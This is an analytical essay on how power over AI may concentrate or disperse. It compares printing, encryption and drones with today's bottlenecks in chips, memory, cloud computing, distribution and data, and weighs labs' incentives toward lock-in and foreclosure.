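Before Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450, scribes in Europe copied books by hand, and a long book could take months to produce. By 1500, more than 200 towns had printers. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar estimates that the price of books fell by two-thirds over those 50 years. Some scribes adapted, including Peter Schöffer, who had copied manuscripts in Paris before he worked with Gutenberg and became one of the first great printers.

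With the printing press, the Catholic Church lost much of its ability to stop arguments from spreading. When Martin Luther criticised the sale of indulgences in 1517, printers in several German-speaking cities reproduced his theses within months, and nobody could have recalled all the copies. The church later published an index of forbidden books, but Protestant printers had no reason to obey it, and some presumably used it to choose what to print.

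Governments had more success controlling the presses. In 1557, the English Crown gave the Stationers' Company, the London guild of the book trade, a near-monopoly on printing and the right to search for illegal books. A decree of 1637 required a licence for every book and limited the number of master printers in London to 20. The rules suited both the Crown, which wanted to suppress sedition and heresy, and established guild members, who wanted fewer competitors. AI licensing could create a similar alliance if governments wanted control and the leading labs wanted protection from newcomers.

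But presses were small enough to hide, and books could cross borders. William Tyndale printed his English New Testament in the German city of Worms in 1526, and merchants smuggled it into England. Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695. Newspapers and provincial presses then multiplied, although the government could still tax papers and prosecute their writers for libel.

It is hard to say how much of this change the technology caused. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that print transformed religion and science by producing many identical copies, which scholars in different places could compare and correct. Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were often pirated and full of errors. In his view, people came to trust print because printers, booksellers and scholars built institutions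 that made it trustworthy. If Johns is right, cheap copying gave people more to read, but they still relied on those institutions to judge which books to trust.

### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments had most of the expertise in strong encryption. Then academic researchers in the United States published public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. British intelligence had discovered the main ideas a few years earlier and kept them secret.

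The American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. In the 1990s, software companies generally had to limit the keys in products they sold abroad to 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used some 250 computers to find such a key in three and a half hours. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities, so at the same speed a 128-bit key would have taken about 10²³ years. Foreign customers therefore had a good reason to buy encryption from companies outside the United States.

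Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it quickly spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years but never charged him. In 1995, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which was much harder to restrict than software. The government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while letting officials obtain a spare key, but hardly anyone wanted to buy it.

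In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program without a licence. The court withdrew that decision to reconsider the case, but in January 2000 the government substantially relaxed the export rules. Civil-liberties campaigners and American companies that were losing foreign sales under the old rules both helped bring this about, though it is unclear which mattered more.

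The American government tried to control encryption and largely failed. This counts against a strong version of the claim in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) that governments bring under their authority every technology that changes the balance of state power. A weaker claim, that governments find other ways to keep their power, is easier to defend. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency had worked to weaken encryption standards and had obtained vast amounts of data from technology companies.

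The FBI has long complained that encryption is leaving investigators in the dark. A group convened by Harvard's Berkman Center disagreed in a 2016 report, *Don't Panic*. The group pointed out that many companies need to read their customers' data to make money, and that phones and household devices reveal a great deal about their owners.

Most people also depend on a few companies for convenient encryption. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering new British users its strongest protection for cloud backups after the government reportedly demanded access. A skilled user could still encrypt a file with free software before uploading it. Encryption dispersed the ability to keep secrets, but Apple could still decide what protection most of its customers had in practice.

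### Drones

For most of the twentieth century, only states could afford much air power. In 2013, the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a small drone that an ordinary person could fly, for less than $1,000. A few years later, Islamic State fighters in Iraq were using commercial drones to drop grenades. Ukraine's soldiers now use enormous numbers of cheap drones. Small workshops assemble many of them from commercial parts and free flight software.

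Audrey Kurth Cronin, in *Power to the People* (2019), warned that open technologies such as drones were giving small groups abilities that only armies used to have. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and colleagues argued that drones were vulnerable to air defences and electronic jamming, and that using them well still required trained people and expensive supporting systems. They studied mostly larger aircraft, before Ukraine began using small drones on its present scale. But Russia and Ukraine have both put great effort into jamming, and a workshop that can build a drone may not be able to keep it working when the enemy changes the frequencies it jams.

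Drone manufacturing remained concentrated. By most estimates, DJI has at least 70% of the world market for consumer drones, and other manufacturers rely heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and magnets. DJI stopped selling to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies continued to get its drones through other buyers. Restricting parts can be more effective. After China sanctioned the American drone company Skydio in October 2024, Skydio began rationing batteries to one per drone.

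### Conditions for dispersal

In the following table, "consent" means whether customers could keep using what they already had if the supplier objected.

| Case | What became cheap | What stayed scarce | Who held it | Use without the supplier's consent? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCs | Assembled computers | Compatible operating systems and processors | Microsoft and Intel | Yes | Users gained computing power, but two firms controlled the standard |
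| Cars | Some parts, but not whole designs | Designs, brands and dealers | Carmakers | Yes | Carmakers kept control, while drivers could choose among brands |
| Server software | Operating systems and web servers | Large data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Yes for software, no for rented machines | Programmers gained, and power regrouped in the cloud |
| Phones | Operating system code and handsets | The main app store | Google | Yes for code, no for new apps from the store | Users gained, and Google kept gatekeeping power |
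| Railways | Freight between major cities | The only line into a small town | Local railway | No | Law limited prices, and power regrouped after deregulation |
| Electricity | Power for factories and homes | Local wires | Local utility | No, unless they had a generator | Monopoly survived under regulation, and users kept much of the gain |
| Telecom fibre | Long-distance data | Connections to homes, then popular online services | Local carriers, then internet companies | No | Long-distance carriers lost, and power regrouped above and below them |
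| Printing | Copies of texts | Permission to print | States and guilds | Yes for readers, no for licensed printers | Power dispersed slowly, despite licensing |
| Cryptography | Strong encryption | Convenient, trusted devices and apps | Phone and app makers | Yes | The ability to keep secrets dispersed widely |
| Drones | Small aircraft | Motors, batteries and mass production | Chinese manufacturers | Mostly, until they needed parts | Use dispersed, while manufacturing stayed concentrated |

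Power dispersed most where people could keep a working copy of the technology and needed little else to use it. Encryption is the best example. It runs on an ordinary computer, and a copy stays useful for a long time. The AES cipher, which the US government adopted as a standard in 2001, is still considered secure. A reader could likewise keep a book for life. An army that loses hundreds of drones a day is in a much weaker position because it depends on its suppliers for replacements.

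Open-weight models resemble both encryption and drones. They are as easy to copy as a cipher, but the largest ones need expensive hardware. They also lose some of their value when better models appear. A hospital might be happy to use the same model for years to summarise patient records, but a company defending its network against attackers who have newer models probably would not be.

Owning a copy of a model also helps governments. Grogan calls open weights an instrument of state control because an agency that holds them can use the model however it likes, and no developer can withdraw it. Dispersing power away from AI companies could therefore increase a state's power over its citizens, especially if the state also has far more hardware than they do.

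Where customers depended on a network they couldn't copy, a legal right to service at a reasonable price was the best substitute for being able to leave. The right worked only if somebody enforced it, as the first decades of American railway regulation show. It also worked better because railways and utilities knew little about their customers' work and seldom competed with them. But such rights are easier to take away than a book or a computer program, and the companies they restrain may help to write them.

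These conditions come from only ten cases, and the cases are not independent. Linux, for example, is part of both the server and the phone cases. The selection also leaves out technologies that never became cheap. States have kept nuclear weapons in few hands for 80 years, partly by controlling the materials needed to make them. Dispersal would look less likely if the list included more such technologies.

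Most of the economic evidence measures prices, profits or market shares, because companies and governments recorded them. Historians know far less about how often a railway refused a customer who had criticised it, or how many writers kept quiet for fear of the licensing authorities. A company or government with enough power may not need to refuse anyone, so even complete records would miss some of its influence.

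## Chips, memory and cloud computing as a bottleneck

A free AI model may need machines that few people own, whereas a free encryption program runs on an ordinary computer. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, so it fills 816 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes up one byte. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes, so a user needs six of them just to hold the model. Compressing the parameters reduces the number of accelerators needed but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

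The machine also has to read the parameters quickly. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of them at a time and has to read about 42 gigabytes from memory to write a single token, so accelerators need high-bandwidth memory beside them. A hosting company can process many customers' requests together and share much of this reading among them. A hospital whose machines stand idle at night can't, so its cost per token may be higher than the hosting company's price, even though both got the weights for free.

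### More machines, more copies

Korinek and Vipra describe trained models as non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of a model doesn't reduce its availability to others. Compute is rivalrous because a chip can do only a limited amount of work in an hour.

Suppose one copy of an open-weight model needs eight accelerators. A university with 80 accelerators can run 10 copies, and a company with 80,000 can run 10,000. If a copy takes an hour to check a program for security flaws, the university needs more than four days to check 1,000 programs. The company can check them all in an hour and have 9,000 copies free for other work.

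How much extra compute matters depends on the task. Once a hospital has enough machines to summarise its patient records, it gains nothing from ten times as many. But more machines are valuable for running experiments, writing personalised messages to millions of voters, or searching for flaws before an opponent finds them. When everyone has the same model, the side with more compute has an advantage in tasks like these.

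Competition among models doesn't remove dependence on the companies that supply chips and cloud computing. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that several competing models may all rely on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. A customer could switch between these models and still depend on the same company.

### How concentrated each layer is

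Akimitsu compared the layers of the AI stack using the HHI. The design tools in the table below are the software engineers use to lay out a chip's circuits, and advanced packaging is the step that joins logic chips to memory. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the smallest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

| Layer | Shares counted by | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
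| Cloud infrastructure | Firm | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chip design tools | Firm | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Firm | About 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | Firm | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | Country | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography | Firm | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 |

The cloud shares come from Synergy Research Group, the memory shares from Counterpoint Research, and the design tool and packaging shares from TrendForce. The gallium figure is based on US Geological Survey estimates. Most of the shares are for 2025, and Akimitsu compiled them in July 2026.

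Akimitsu squares only the shares of suppliers that a source lists individually, so the results are lower bounds. TSMC's 90% share of advanced packaging gives an HHI of 8,100, which would rise to 8,200 if a single rival had the other 10%. For AI accelerators, Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share, about 86%, which implies an HHI of at least 7,396. The cloud figure is one of the less reliable ones because it uses revenue from all cloud services as a stand-in for computing capacity, and a company's share of accelerators could be quite different from its share of that revenue.

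Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises upstream, from models to minerals. This is broadly right for the layers in the table, but copper mining, near the bottom of the stack, scores only 1,206. The comparison also measures some layers by firm and others by country. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all American, so counting cloud computing by country would raise its index to at least 63², or 3,969.

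### The price lever and the denial lever

The owner of a bottleneck can charge more for an input or refuse to supply it. Akimitsu uses a simple formula for the effect of a higher price:

percentage rise in the product's cost = θ × percentage rise in the input's price

where θ is the input's share of the product's cost. In the gallium example, θ was 0.1%, so doubling the price added only 0.1%. Servers are at the other extreme. Epoch AI, which Akimitsu cites, estimates that they account for 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre, so doubling their price would make the data centre 60% more expensive. For large price rises, the formula assumes that buyers can't manage with less of the input.

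The denial lever doesn't depend on θ, because a manufacturer can't make the product without the input. Denial takes effect much faster in some layers than in others. A cloud company can shut off a customer's machines within minutes. A company that owns its accelerators can keep using them after deliveries stop, although it falls behind as rivals install newer ones. A gallium shortage affects only new hardware, and only once manufacturers have used up their stocks. So the owners of the layers with the highest HHI can't always do the most immediate damage. Cloud computing has the lowest HHI in the table, but a customer that can't find another provider has no time to prepare for a shutoff.

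### Denial in practice

China's restrictions on gallium have so far not stopped American AI companies from building data centres, although the price outside China rose sharply after China banned exports to the United States in 2024. AI accelerators are made mostly of silicon. Gallium goes mainly into power converters, radio chips and the lasers in some optical links, and buyers could draw on stocks or look for supplies in other countries. In November 2025, during a truce in the trade war, China suspended the ban until 27 November 2026 but kept its licensing system, so it could still decide, shipment by shipment, who received the metal.

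The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but it has alternated between tightening and loosening the restrictions. In December 2025, it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful accelerator. By May 2026, officials had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), although the records listed the chips as approved, not shipped. H200 deliveries were still negligible in July because of scrutiny in Washington and Beijing, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026).

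Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, which ended on 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips, roughly a ninth of the number licensed. By mid-November it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The Chinese government had its own reason to discourage purchases, because local chipmakers need customers. A country that turns down foreign chips has less compute now but may become harder to threaten later.

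Losing these sales hardly hurt Nvidia. They were only 2% of its revenue for the quarter, and it expected total revenue to grow by another 12% the next quarter without selling any data-centre computing products to China. When chips are scarce, a seller that loses one customer can sell to another, so a government gives up less by blocking sales.

On 19 November, the United States extended its chip export controls to cover rented computing power. The Commerce Department office that administers the controls said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits (BIS 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or certain other countries.

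Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly the capacity of 760 H200s, at a single site or across linked sites. Chinese companies could still rent enough computing power to run about 95 copies of a model that needs eight accelerators, but far too little to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

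The same rule removed an export classification for AI model weights, which the US government had created in January 2025 and then decided not to enforce. The government dropped this control on copying certain models while tightening its control over the machines that run them.

It is harder to say how well denying China chips has worked. After four years of chip controls, the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind the American frontier on general benchmarks. Chinese developers have presumably had to economise on compute, and some may have relied on rented machines abroad or on distillation. But users outside China can download Chinese models and run them on hardware that China isn't allowed to buy. Chip controls therefore limit the use of Chinese models abroad much less directly than they limit how much AI Chinese companies can run themselves.

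### Where the profits are

Suppliers of chips and memory now earn far more than the labs, as we would expect if commodity models shift profit to neighbouring layers.

| Company | Quarter | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (accelerators) | August–October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| SK hynix (memory) | July–September 2026 | About $78 billion | $62.8 billion | 80% |
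| TSMC (chip manufacturing) | July–September 2026 | $46.7 billion | About $27 billion | 59% |
| Amazon's cloud division | July–September 2025 | $33.0 billion | $11.4 billion | 35% |
| Google's cloud division | July–September 2025 | $15.2 billion | $3.6 billion | 24% |
| Anthropic (models) | July–September 2026 | About $16 billion | About $6 billion, before salaries and other costs | Less than 38% |

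The first row comes from Nvidia's own results, and TSMC's revenue and margin come from 郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. The cloud figures, published by Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are a year older than the others and may understate current profits. Anthropic's row is a rough estimate, calculated as its revenue of about $65 billion minus the nearly $40 billion a year it spends on compute and infrastructure.

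Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so it charged about four times the direct cost of what it sold. If Nvidia raised prices by 1%, it would lose only about 1.3% of its sales, according to the same pricing rule that gave a loss of at most 2.6% for Anthropic. The rule is only a rough guide during a shortage, when Nvidia might lose no sales at all. The margin also makes compute much more expensive for everyone else. If Nvidia's products made up half the cost of a data centre, selling them at direct cost would make the data centre about 37% cheaper.

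It is less clear that profit has *moved* from the labs to their suppliers. Nvidia's gross margin was already 73.4% a year earlier and barely rose while OpenAI cut the price of one of its models by 80%. Nvidia's operating profit more than doubled because it sold far more. SK hynix's margin rose steeply, but a memory shortage explains that better than cheap models do. The labs were never very profitable, so their suppliers had little profit to take from them. Cheap models probably helped the suppliers by increasing use, but the race to train better models probably helped them too, and that race would continue even if models were not commodities.

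Much of this money also hasn't come from AI users. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $25 billion a quarter, less than a third of Nvidia's operating profit. Cloud companies and investors are paying for chips out of other income, borrowing and savings because they expect AI to earn much more. If they lose confidence, Nvidia's profits could fall quickly. Railway companies in the 1840s also paid their suppliers before their shareholders got disappointing returns.

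A company can use such profits, while they last, to buy control of other layers. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open models, for $12.93 billion, or about 15 days of Nvidia's recent operating profit. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. If the purchase goes ahead, the site's more than 18 million users will depend on Nvidia to keep that promise, even if their models run on a competitor's hardware.

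### Limits on the chipmakers' power

A chipmaker that sells to every lab does not automatically control any of them. Nvidia earns more when many companies compete to buy its chips, which gives it a reason to support newcomers. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, the largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the quarter. Smaller cloud companies, other industries and governments bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Over that year, the largest companies' share of data-centre sales fell from about 69% to 56%.

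In a shortage, the seller must decide who gets chips first. Marciniak argues that private companies come closest to governing people when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively appeal against them. All four conditions may hold for a start-up that waits a year for accelerators while a larger rival gets them immediately. The start-up may never learn whether it had to wait because it was too small, ordered too late or had annoyed its supplier.

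The bottlenecks are also spread across countries that depend on one another. Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced logic chips, ASML is in the Netherlands, the two largest makers of high-bandwidth memory are in South Korea, and Nvidia designs its accelerators in the United States. Each country could stop much of the industry, which is a dangerous power, but none could easily build AI alone because it would have to replace what the others supply.

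Mutual dependence can discourage countries from cutting off each other's supplies. In May 2025, the United States told the leading suppliers of chip design tools that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the restriction about five weeks later, as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to speed up exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in magnets and electronics. This restraint may weaken as each side builds replacements, and it offers little protection to countries that control no bottleneck.

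Large buyers can avoid Nvidia's prices by designing their own chips. Google has used its own AI accelerators, called TPUs, since 2015, and in October 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million of them. Amazon and Microsoft have also designed their own chips. A second supplier can lower prices even if its product is worse, but this competition seems not to have had much effect yet, judging by Nvidia's margin. Most of the companies with the best alternatives are cloud companies, so customers who switch from Nvidia may become more dependent on Google or Amazon.

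Most of these alternatives also need the same manufacturer, TSMC. Its chairman, C. C. Wei, says nearly every AI company works with it, as 郑 reports. If Google takes half of Nvidia's business, the accelerator market will become less concentrated, but TSMC may make just as many chips.

The shortage of chips and memory may be temporary. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on expansion in 2026, and expects to double its annual output of 2-nanometre chips, its most advanced, in 2027. Memory makers have often responded to high prices by building too much capacity. But TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would grow or shrink, because customers kept raising their orders. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. By reserving so much future output, Nvidia may leave its rivals short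 of supply even after new factories open.

### What would loosen the bottleneck

More chip factories would help everyone who buys compute, but they wouldn't necessarily weaken the largest manufacturer. TSMC plans 13 new plants in Taiwan for advanced chips and packaging and five or six abroad, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). It is considering Texas as well as Arizona, where it has moved up production at its second plant to the third quarter of 2027. It is also discussing a joint project with Terafab, a chipmaking venture of Tesla and SpaceX, but insists on operating any plant itself. New plants outside Taiwan would reduce the damage from a war or earthquake there and give the American government more control over supply. They would do much less for a customer that wants an alternative to TSMC, because that customer would need a competitor such as Samsung or Intel.

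Gallium should be much easier to deal with. Akimitsu reports that Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina, the raw material for aluminium, but recover almost none of the gallium in it. They could add recovery equipment to existing plants without opening new mines. One study Akimitsu cites estimates that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times current gallium production.

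Private companies have been reluctant to invest in gallium production outside China because a Chinese producer could cut its price until they failed. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each gave up production when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. A government could reduce this risk by guaranteeing a minimum price or promising to buy a certain amount. This would be affordable because gallium is a small share of a chip's cost. If that share is 0.1%, a manufacturer that pays ten times the present price for gallium spends only 0.9% more on the chip. Chipmakers outside China would have a more secure supply, and China would lose a bargaining tool.

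Public compute would mainly benefit researchers. Marciniak warns that universities without enough machines can't check companies' claims about frontier models, and that free cloud credits may steer research towards topics that suit the company providing them. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia accelerators. It could run about 680 copies of a model that needs eight accelerators, and could probably train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which used 2,048 weaker Nvidia chips for about two months in 2024. But Meta alone planned to have 64 times as many accelerators by the end of 2024.

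A public machine of this size could therefore support independent testing and useful specialised models, but it couldn't keep up with the frontier. The government that pays for it also decides who may use it, so researchers studying politically awkward subjects would need an independent body to allocate time. Public computers let researchers work without the cloud companies, but they still depend on chipmakers, and those that use Nvidia's chips add to Nvidia's sales.

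A cheaper measure would be to require the largest cloud companies to serve customers on equal terms, as the law eventually required railways to do. A start-up could then challenge a refusal or an unexplained delay. This would protect small customers most, because large ones can already bargain. It would need a regulator able to check whether a company really had no machines available, and it would not increase the supply of chips.

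Building data centres in more democracies would make it harder for one government to switch off everyone's AI. It could also make use of spare electricity in other countries, whereas in the United States a typical new power plant now waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from under two years in 2008. But residents near the new data centres may be worse off. Marciniak notes that data centres' demand for electricity has contributed to delays in housing development in parts of London.

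However, moving the machines abroad would not remove them from American control. Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced accelerators to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the customer qualifies as a company with American headquarters. A Brazilian company may therefore have to wait for an export licence before it can equip a data centre in São Paulo, while an American cloud company can import the same chips as long as the shipment is reported. Brazil would get more computing capacity, and its government could regulate the building, but Brazilian companies might still have to rent the machines from an American company.

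## Distribution, customer lock-in and data as a bottleneck

A lab whose model has become easy to replace can try to sell products that are harder to replace. Narayanan and Kapur expect the labs to escape commodity pricing by following the makers of business software, who have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades. Business software costs almost nothing to copy, stays useful for years and is hard to replace, whereas a model's answers cost money to produce every time and the customer can get the next one from another provider.

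The move has already begun. ChatGPT brought in about two-thirds of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026). Narayanan and Kapur expect the labs to sell software that works with a company's internal documents next, and eventually "digital workers". They suggest that Anthropic's Claude Tag, released in June 2026, may be the first such product from a major lab. An agent that worked with every team would learn things about the company that nobody had written down, and could become impossible for the company to replace. Labs would then be competing for the money companies spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software. Companies can also see the danger of depending on such an agent, and Narayanan and Kapur expect digital workers to meet the most resistance.

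The labs also compete with Microsoft and Google, which already sell the software that offices use. Customers could become locked in to one of these older companies, with the labs as its interchangeable suppliers.

### Five ways to keep customers

The longer a company uses an assistant, the more it builds around the assistant, including stored conversations, indexed documents, custom instructions and routines. The company can swap the model in an afternoon, but rebuilding the rest takes much longer. OpenAI's Company Knowledge feature and Anthropic's Claude Cowork both encourage companies to build more around the assistant. Narayanan and Kapur think it is uncertain how well this will keep customers from switching, because open standards could let a company connect any agent to its systems.

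Software makers also keep customers through ecosystems. Windows, for example, became harder to leave as more programs appeared for it. OpenAI tried to build an ecosystem with its GPT Store, where people share customised versions of ChatGPT, but the store was unsuccessful. Claude's plugins are still too limited to make switching hard. Of the sources of lock-in, ecosystems have so far done the least to keep AI customers.

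Labs already use multi-year contracts and prepaid credits to keep customers. Narayanan and Kapur doubt that these terms will last, because experienced buyers will demand the right to leave and antitrust regulators can easily spot such terms. Bundling may be more effective. When Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant in Microsoft 365, a rival has to persuade the customer to pay for a second product.

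Yet Besanson reports that customers had bought only 15 million Copilot seats by the end of 2025, compared with 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 seats. Copilot's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026. Microsoft charged extra for the full Copilot, so these figures don't show what a free bundle would do. But building Copilot into familiar software was not enough to win most customers.

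Habits and attachment are harder to measure. The protests over GPT-4o showed that some users cared about that model's manner, but not how many would have left. Office workers may also get worse at writing without an assistant and better at using one product. A buyer of strategic advice may be unable to tell good work from bad even afterwards, and so stay with a supplier it trusts, as many people do with lawyers. Narayanan and Kapur call this last idea speculative.

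Finally, a seller can charge for outcomes instead of tokens. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, introduced a fee of 99 cents for each conversation its AI agent resolves. If customers can't easily leave, such a fee lets the seller take a larger share of what they gain, though the fee itself doesn't lock them in. Narayanan and Kapur think the labs know too little about their customers' work to charge this way widely any time soon. If a lab charges per resolved request, customers have a reason to put several problems into one request, and the lab has a reason to close requests without solving them.

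### Four kinds of data

People often say that data protects AI companies from competition, but the word covers assets with different owners.

| Data | Who controls it | Evidence that it keeps rivals out |
|---|---|---|
| Public text for training | Authors and publishers own much of it, but many developers can collect it | Weak |
| A customer's own records | The customer, often through a software supplier | Strong for business software, but this often works against the labs |
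| Usage traces, such as searches and clicks | The company that runs the service | Strong in search, weak so far in AI |
| Accumulated memory | The assistant's provider, on the user's behalf | Plausible but largely unmeasured |

Public text can't be much of a barrier if several labs have reached the frontier and open models follow about three months later. Azoulay and colleagues were more concerned about non-public training data, such as an archive that a publisher licenses to one lab. An exclusive licence could give that lab an advantage in a field such as law or medicine, even if every lab had the same public text.

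Companies usually keep their records in systems such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, largely out of the labs' reach. The suppliers of those systems may therefore be able to decide which AI agents can read the records. Companies have also been reluctant to let labs train on their data. Narayanan and Kapur warn that this may not last, because a lab needs only one willing customer in each industry to start learning from it.

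The best evidence that usage data matters comes from search engines. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google has had more than 90% of the European market for decades and uses what people search for and click on to improve its results. Better results then attract more searches. AI companies could similarly learn from which suggestions programmers accept, but rivals match new models quickly, which suggests that this advantage is still small.

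An AI assistant's memory includes details about a user's family, health and work. Much of it is ordinary text that the user could copy to another assistant. A company's agents are harder to move because their memory is linked to permissions and connections to other software.

### A supplier that competes with its customers

Anthropic sells access to Claude to companies such as Cursor, which makes coding tools. It also sells a competing tool, Claude Code, which by April 2026 had 54% of the market for AI programming tools, according to Besanson. Anthropic might therefore profit from giving Cursor slower or less reliable service than Claude Code gets. This would be a form of foreclosure, in which a firm uses its control of an input to shut out rivals that need it.

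Besanson's model weighs the customers a supplier would win against the access fees it would lose. Suppose each rival pays a lab $1 million a year, and worse service would move 10,000 customers to the lab's own tool, on which it makes $200 each. The lab gains $2 million. If one rival leaves in response, the lab is still $1 million ahead, but if three leave, it is $1 million behind. In symbols, the supplier treats rivals worse if

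α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q

On the left, α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model, m is the supplier's margin on its own application, S is that application's market share and s is each rival's share. On the right, p is the access fee, ρ is the chance that a rival takes part in the market, q is the quality of service that rival gets, and η is the percentage by which ρ falls when q falls by 1%.

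Besanson's economic model has only one supplier, and the supplier's rivals are identical. It represents their ability to switch to another lab only through a higher η. Besanson acknowledges that tools for switching between AI models weaken the supplier's incentive to discriminate. Interchangeable AI models therefore protect application makers here, because a lab that mistreats them loses their fees. The protection fades if a rival builds its product around one AI model and then finds it expensive to move. In a two-period extension, the supplier treats rivals well until they depend on it, then worsens their service until they are barely willing to stay.

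Besanson also estimates how large the difference in service would be at each company, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calls the results illustrative, but they are less reliable than that suggests. Google's figure is 0.27, yet the inputs Besanson lists for Google (an α of 0.8, a margin of 0.4 and 20 rivals) limit the left side of the formula to at most about 0.08. The model is useful for understanding the incentive, but not for ranking companies.

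As of April 2026, there was no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code. Developers had complained that Opus 4.6 was getting worse, and some suspected Anthropic had moved computing capacity to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. An ordinary shortage of capacity would look much the same from outside. Besanson proposes a test in which auditors send identical requests through a company's own application and through its paid interface, at the same time of day, for several months.

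### When integration helps

Ownership of both the model and the application can also benefit users. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study one application company that adapts a developer's model and later gets the chance to switch to a newcomer's. Experience with the first model makes it cheaper to keep adapting that model. But anything the first developer has published, such as weights and tools, makes the newcomer's model cheaper to adapt too. The application company stays if

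k × Q₁ ≥ o

where Q₁ is the work it put into adaptation in the first period, k is how much it learned from that work and o is how open the first developer was.

If the developer and the application company merge, the access fee between them disappears and they invest more in adaptation. But the merged company uses only its own model. The results below come from Xu and colleagues' formulas, with values from one of their illustrations. Higher numbers mean a better application.

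| Learning (k) | Separate companies, first and second period | Merged company, first and second period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1, then 14.1 after switching | 6.3, then 10.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.7, then 7.5 without switching | 6.3, then 14.1 |

When learning is weak, the merger improves the application at first but later stops the company from switching to a model that is cheaper to adapt. When learning is stronger, the company would have kept the same model even if it had stayed independent, so the merger doesn't remove any option it would have used, and it improves the application in both periods.

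These results assume that the two models are equally capable, that the newcomer charges a low price, that experience with one model is useless with the other, and that a merged company can't use an outside model at all. When Xu and colleagues let the merged company use the newcomer's model for some of its work, users do better than when that model is completely excluded. Microsoft behaves more like a company with this partial access. It was OpenAI's most important partner, but by March 2026 its customers could choose Claude for many tasks in Copilot.

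The two papers reach different conclusions about integration partly because only Besanson's includes downstream competitors that the supplier could harm. Xu and colleagues include only one application company, so their analysis can't show how a merged firm might mistreat other companies that buy the same AI model.

### Who chooses the default

Apple decides which assistant iPhone users see first, even though Google supplies the underlying technology. Apple's new Siri runs on five models built from Google's Gemini, according to *Gemini-Powered Siri* (Pritchard, 2026). The Siri app opens with Apple's own assistant but lets users switch quickly to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Code in test versions of Apple's software suggests that users may later be able to replace Siri with Claude or ChatGPT (AppleInsider, 2026, *Siri AI is built to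 be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT*), though it doesn't guarantee that Apple will allow this.

Google controls Android and also makes Gemini, an AI assistant that runs on it. Gemini has full access to the phone's functions, while rival assistants have had only restricted access. About 60% of people in the EU use Android phones, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

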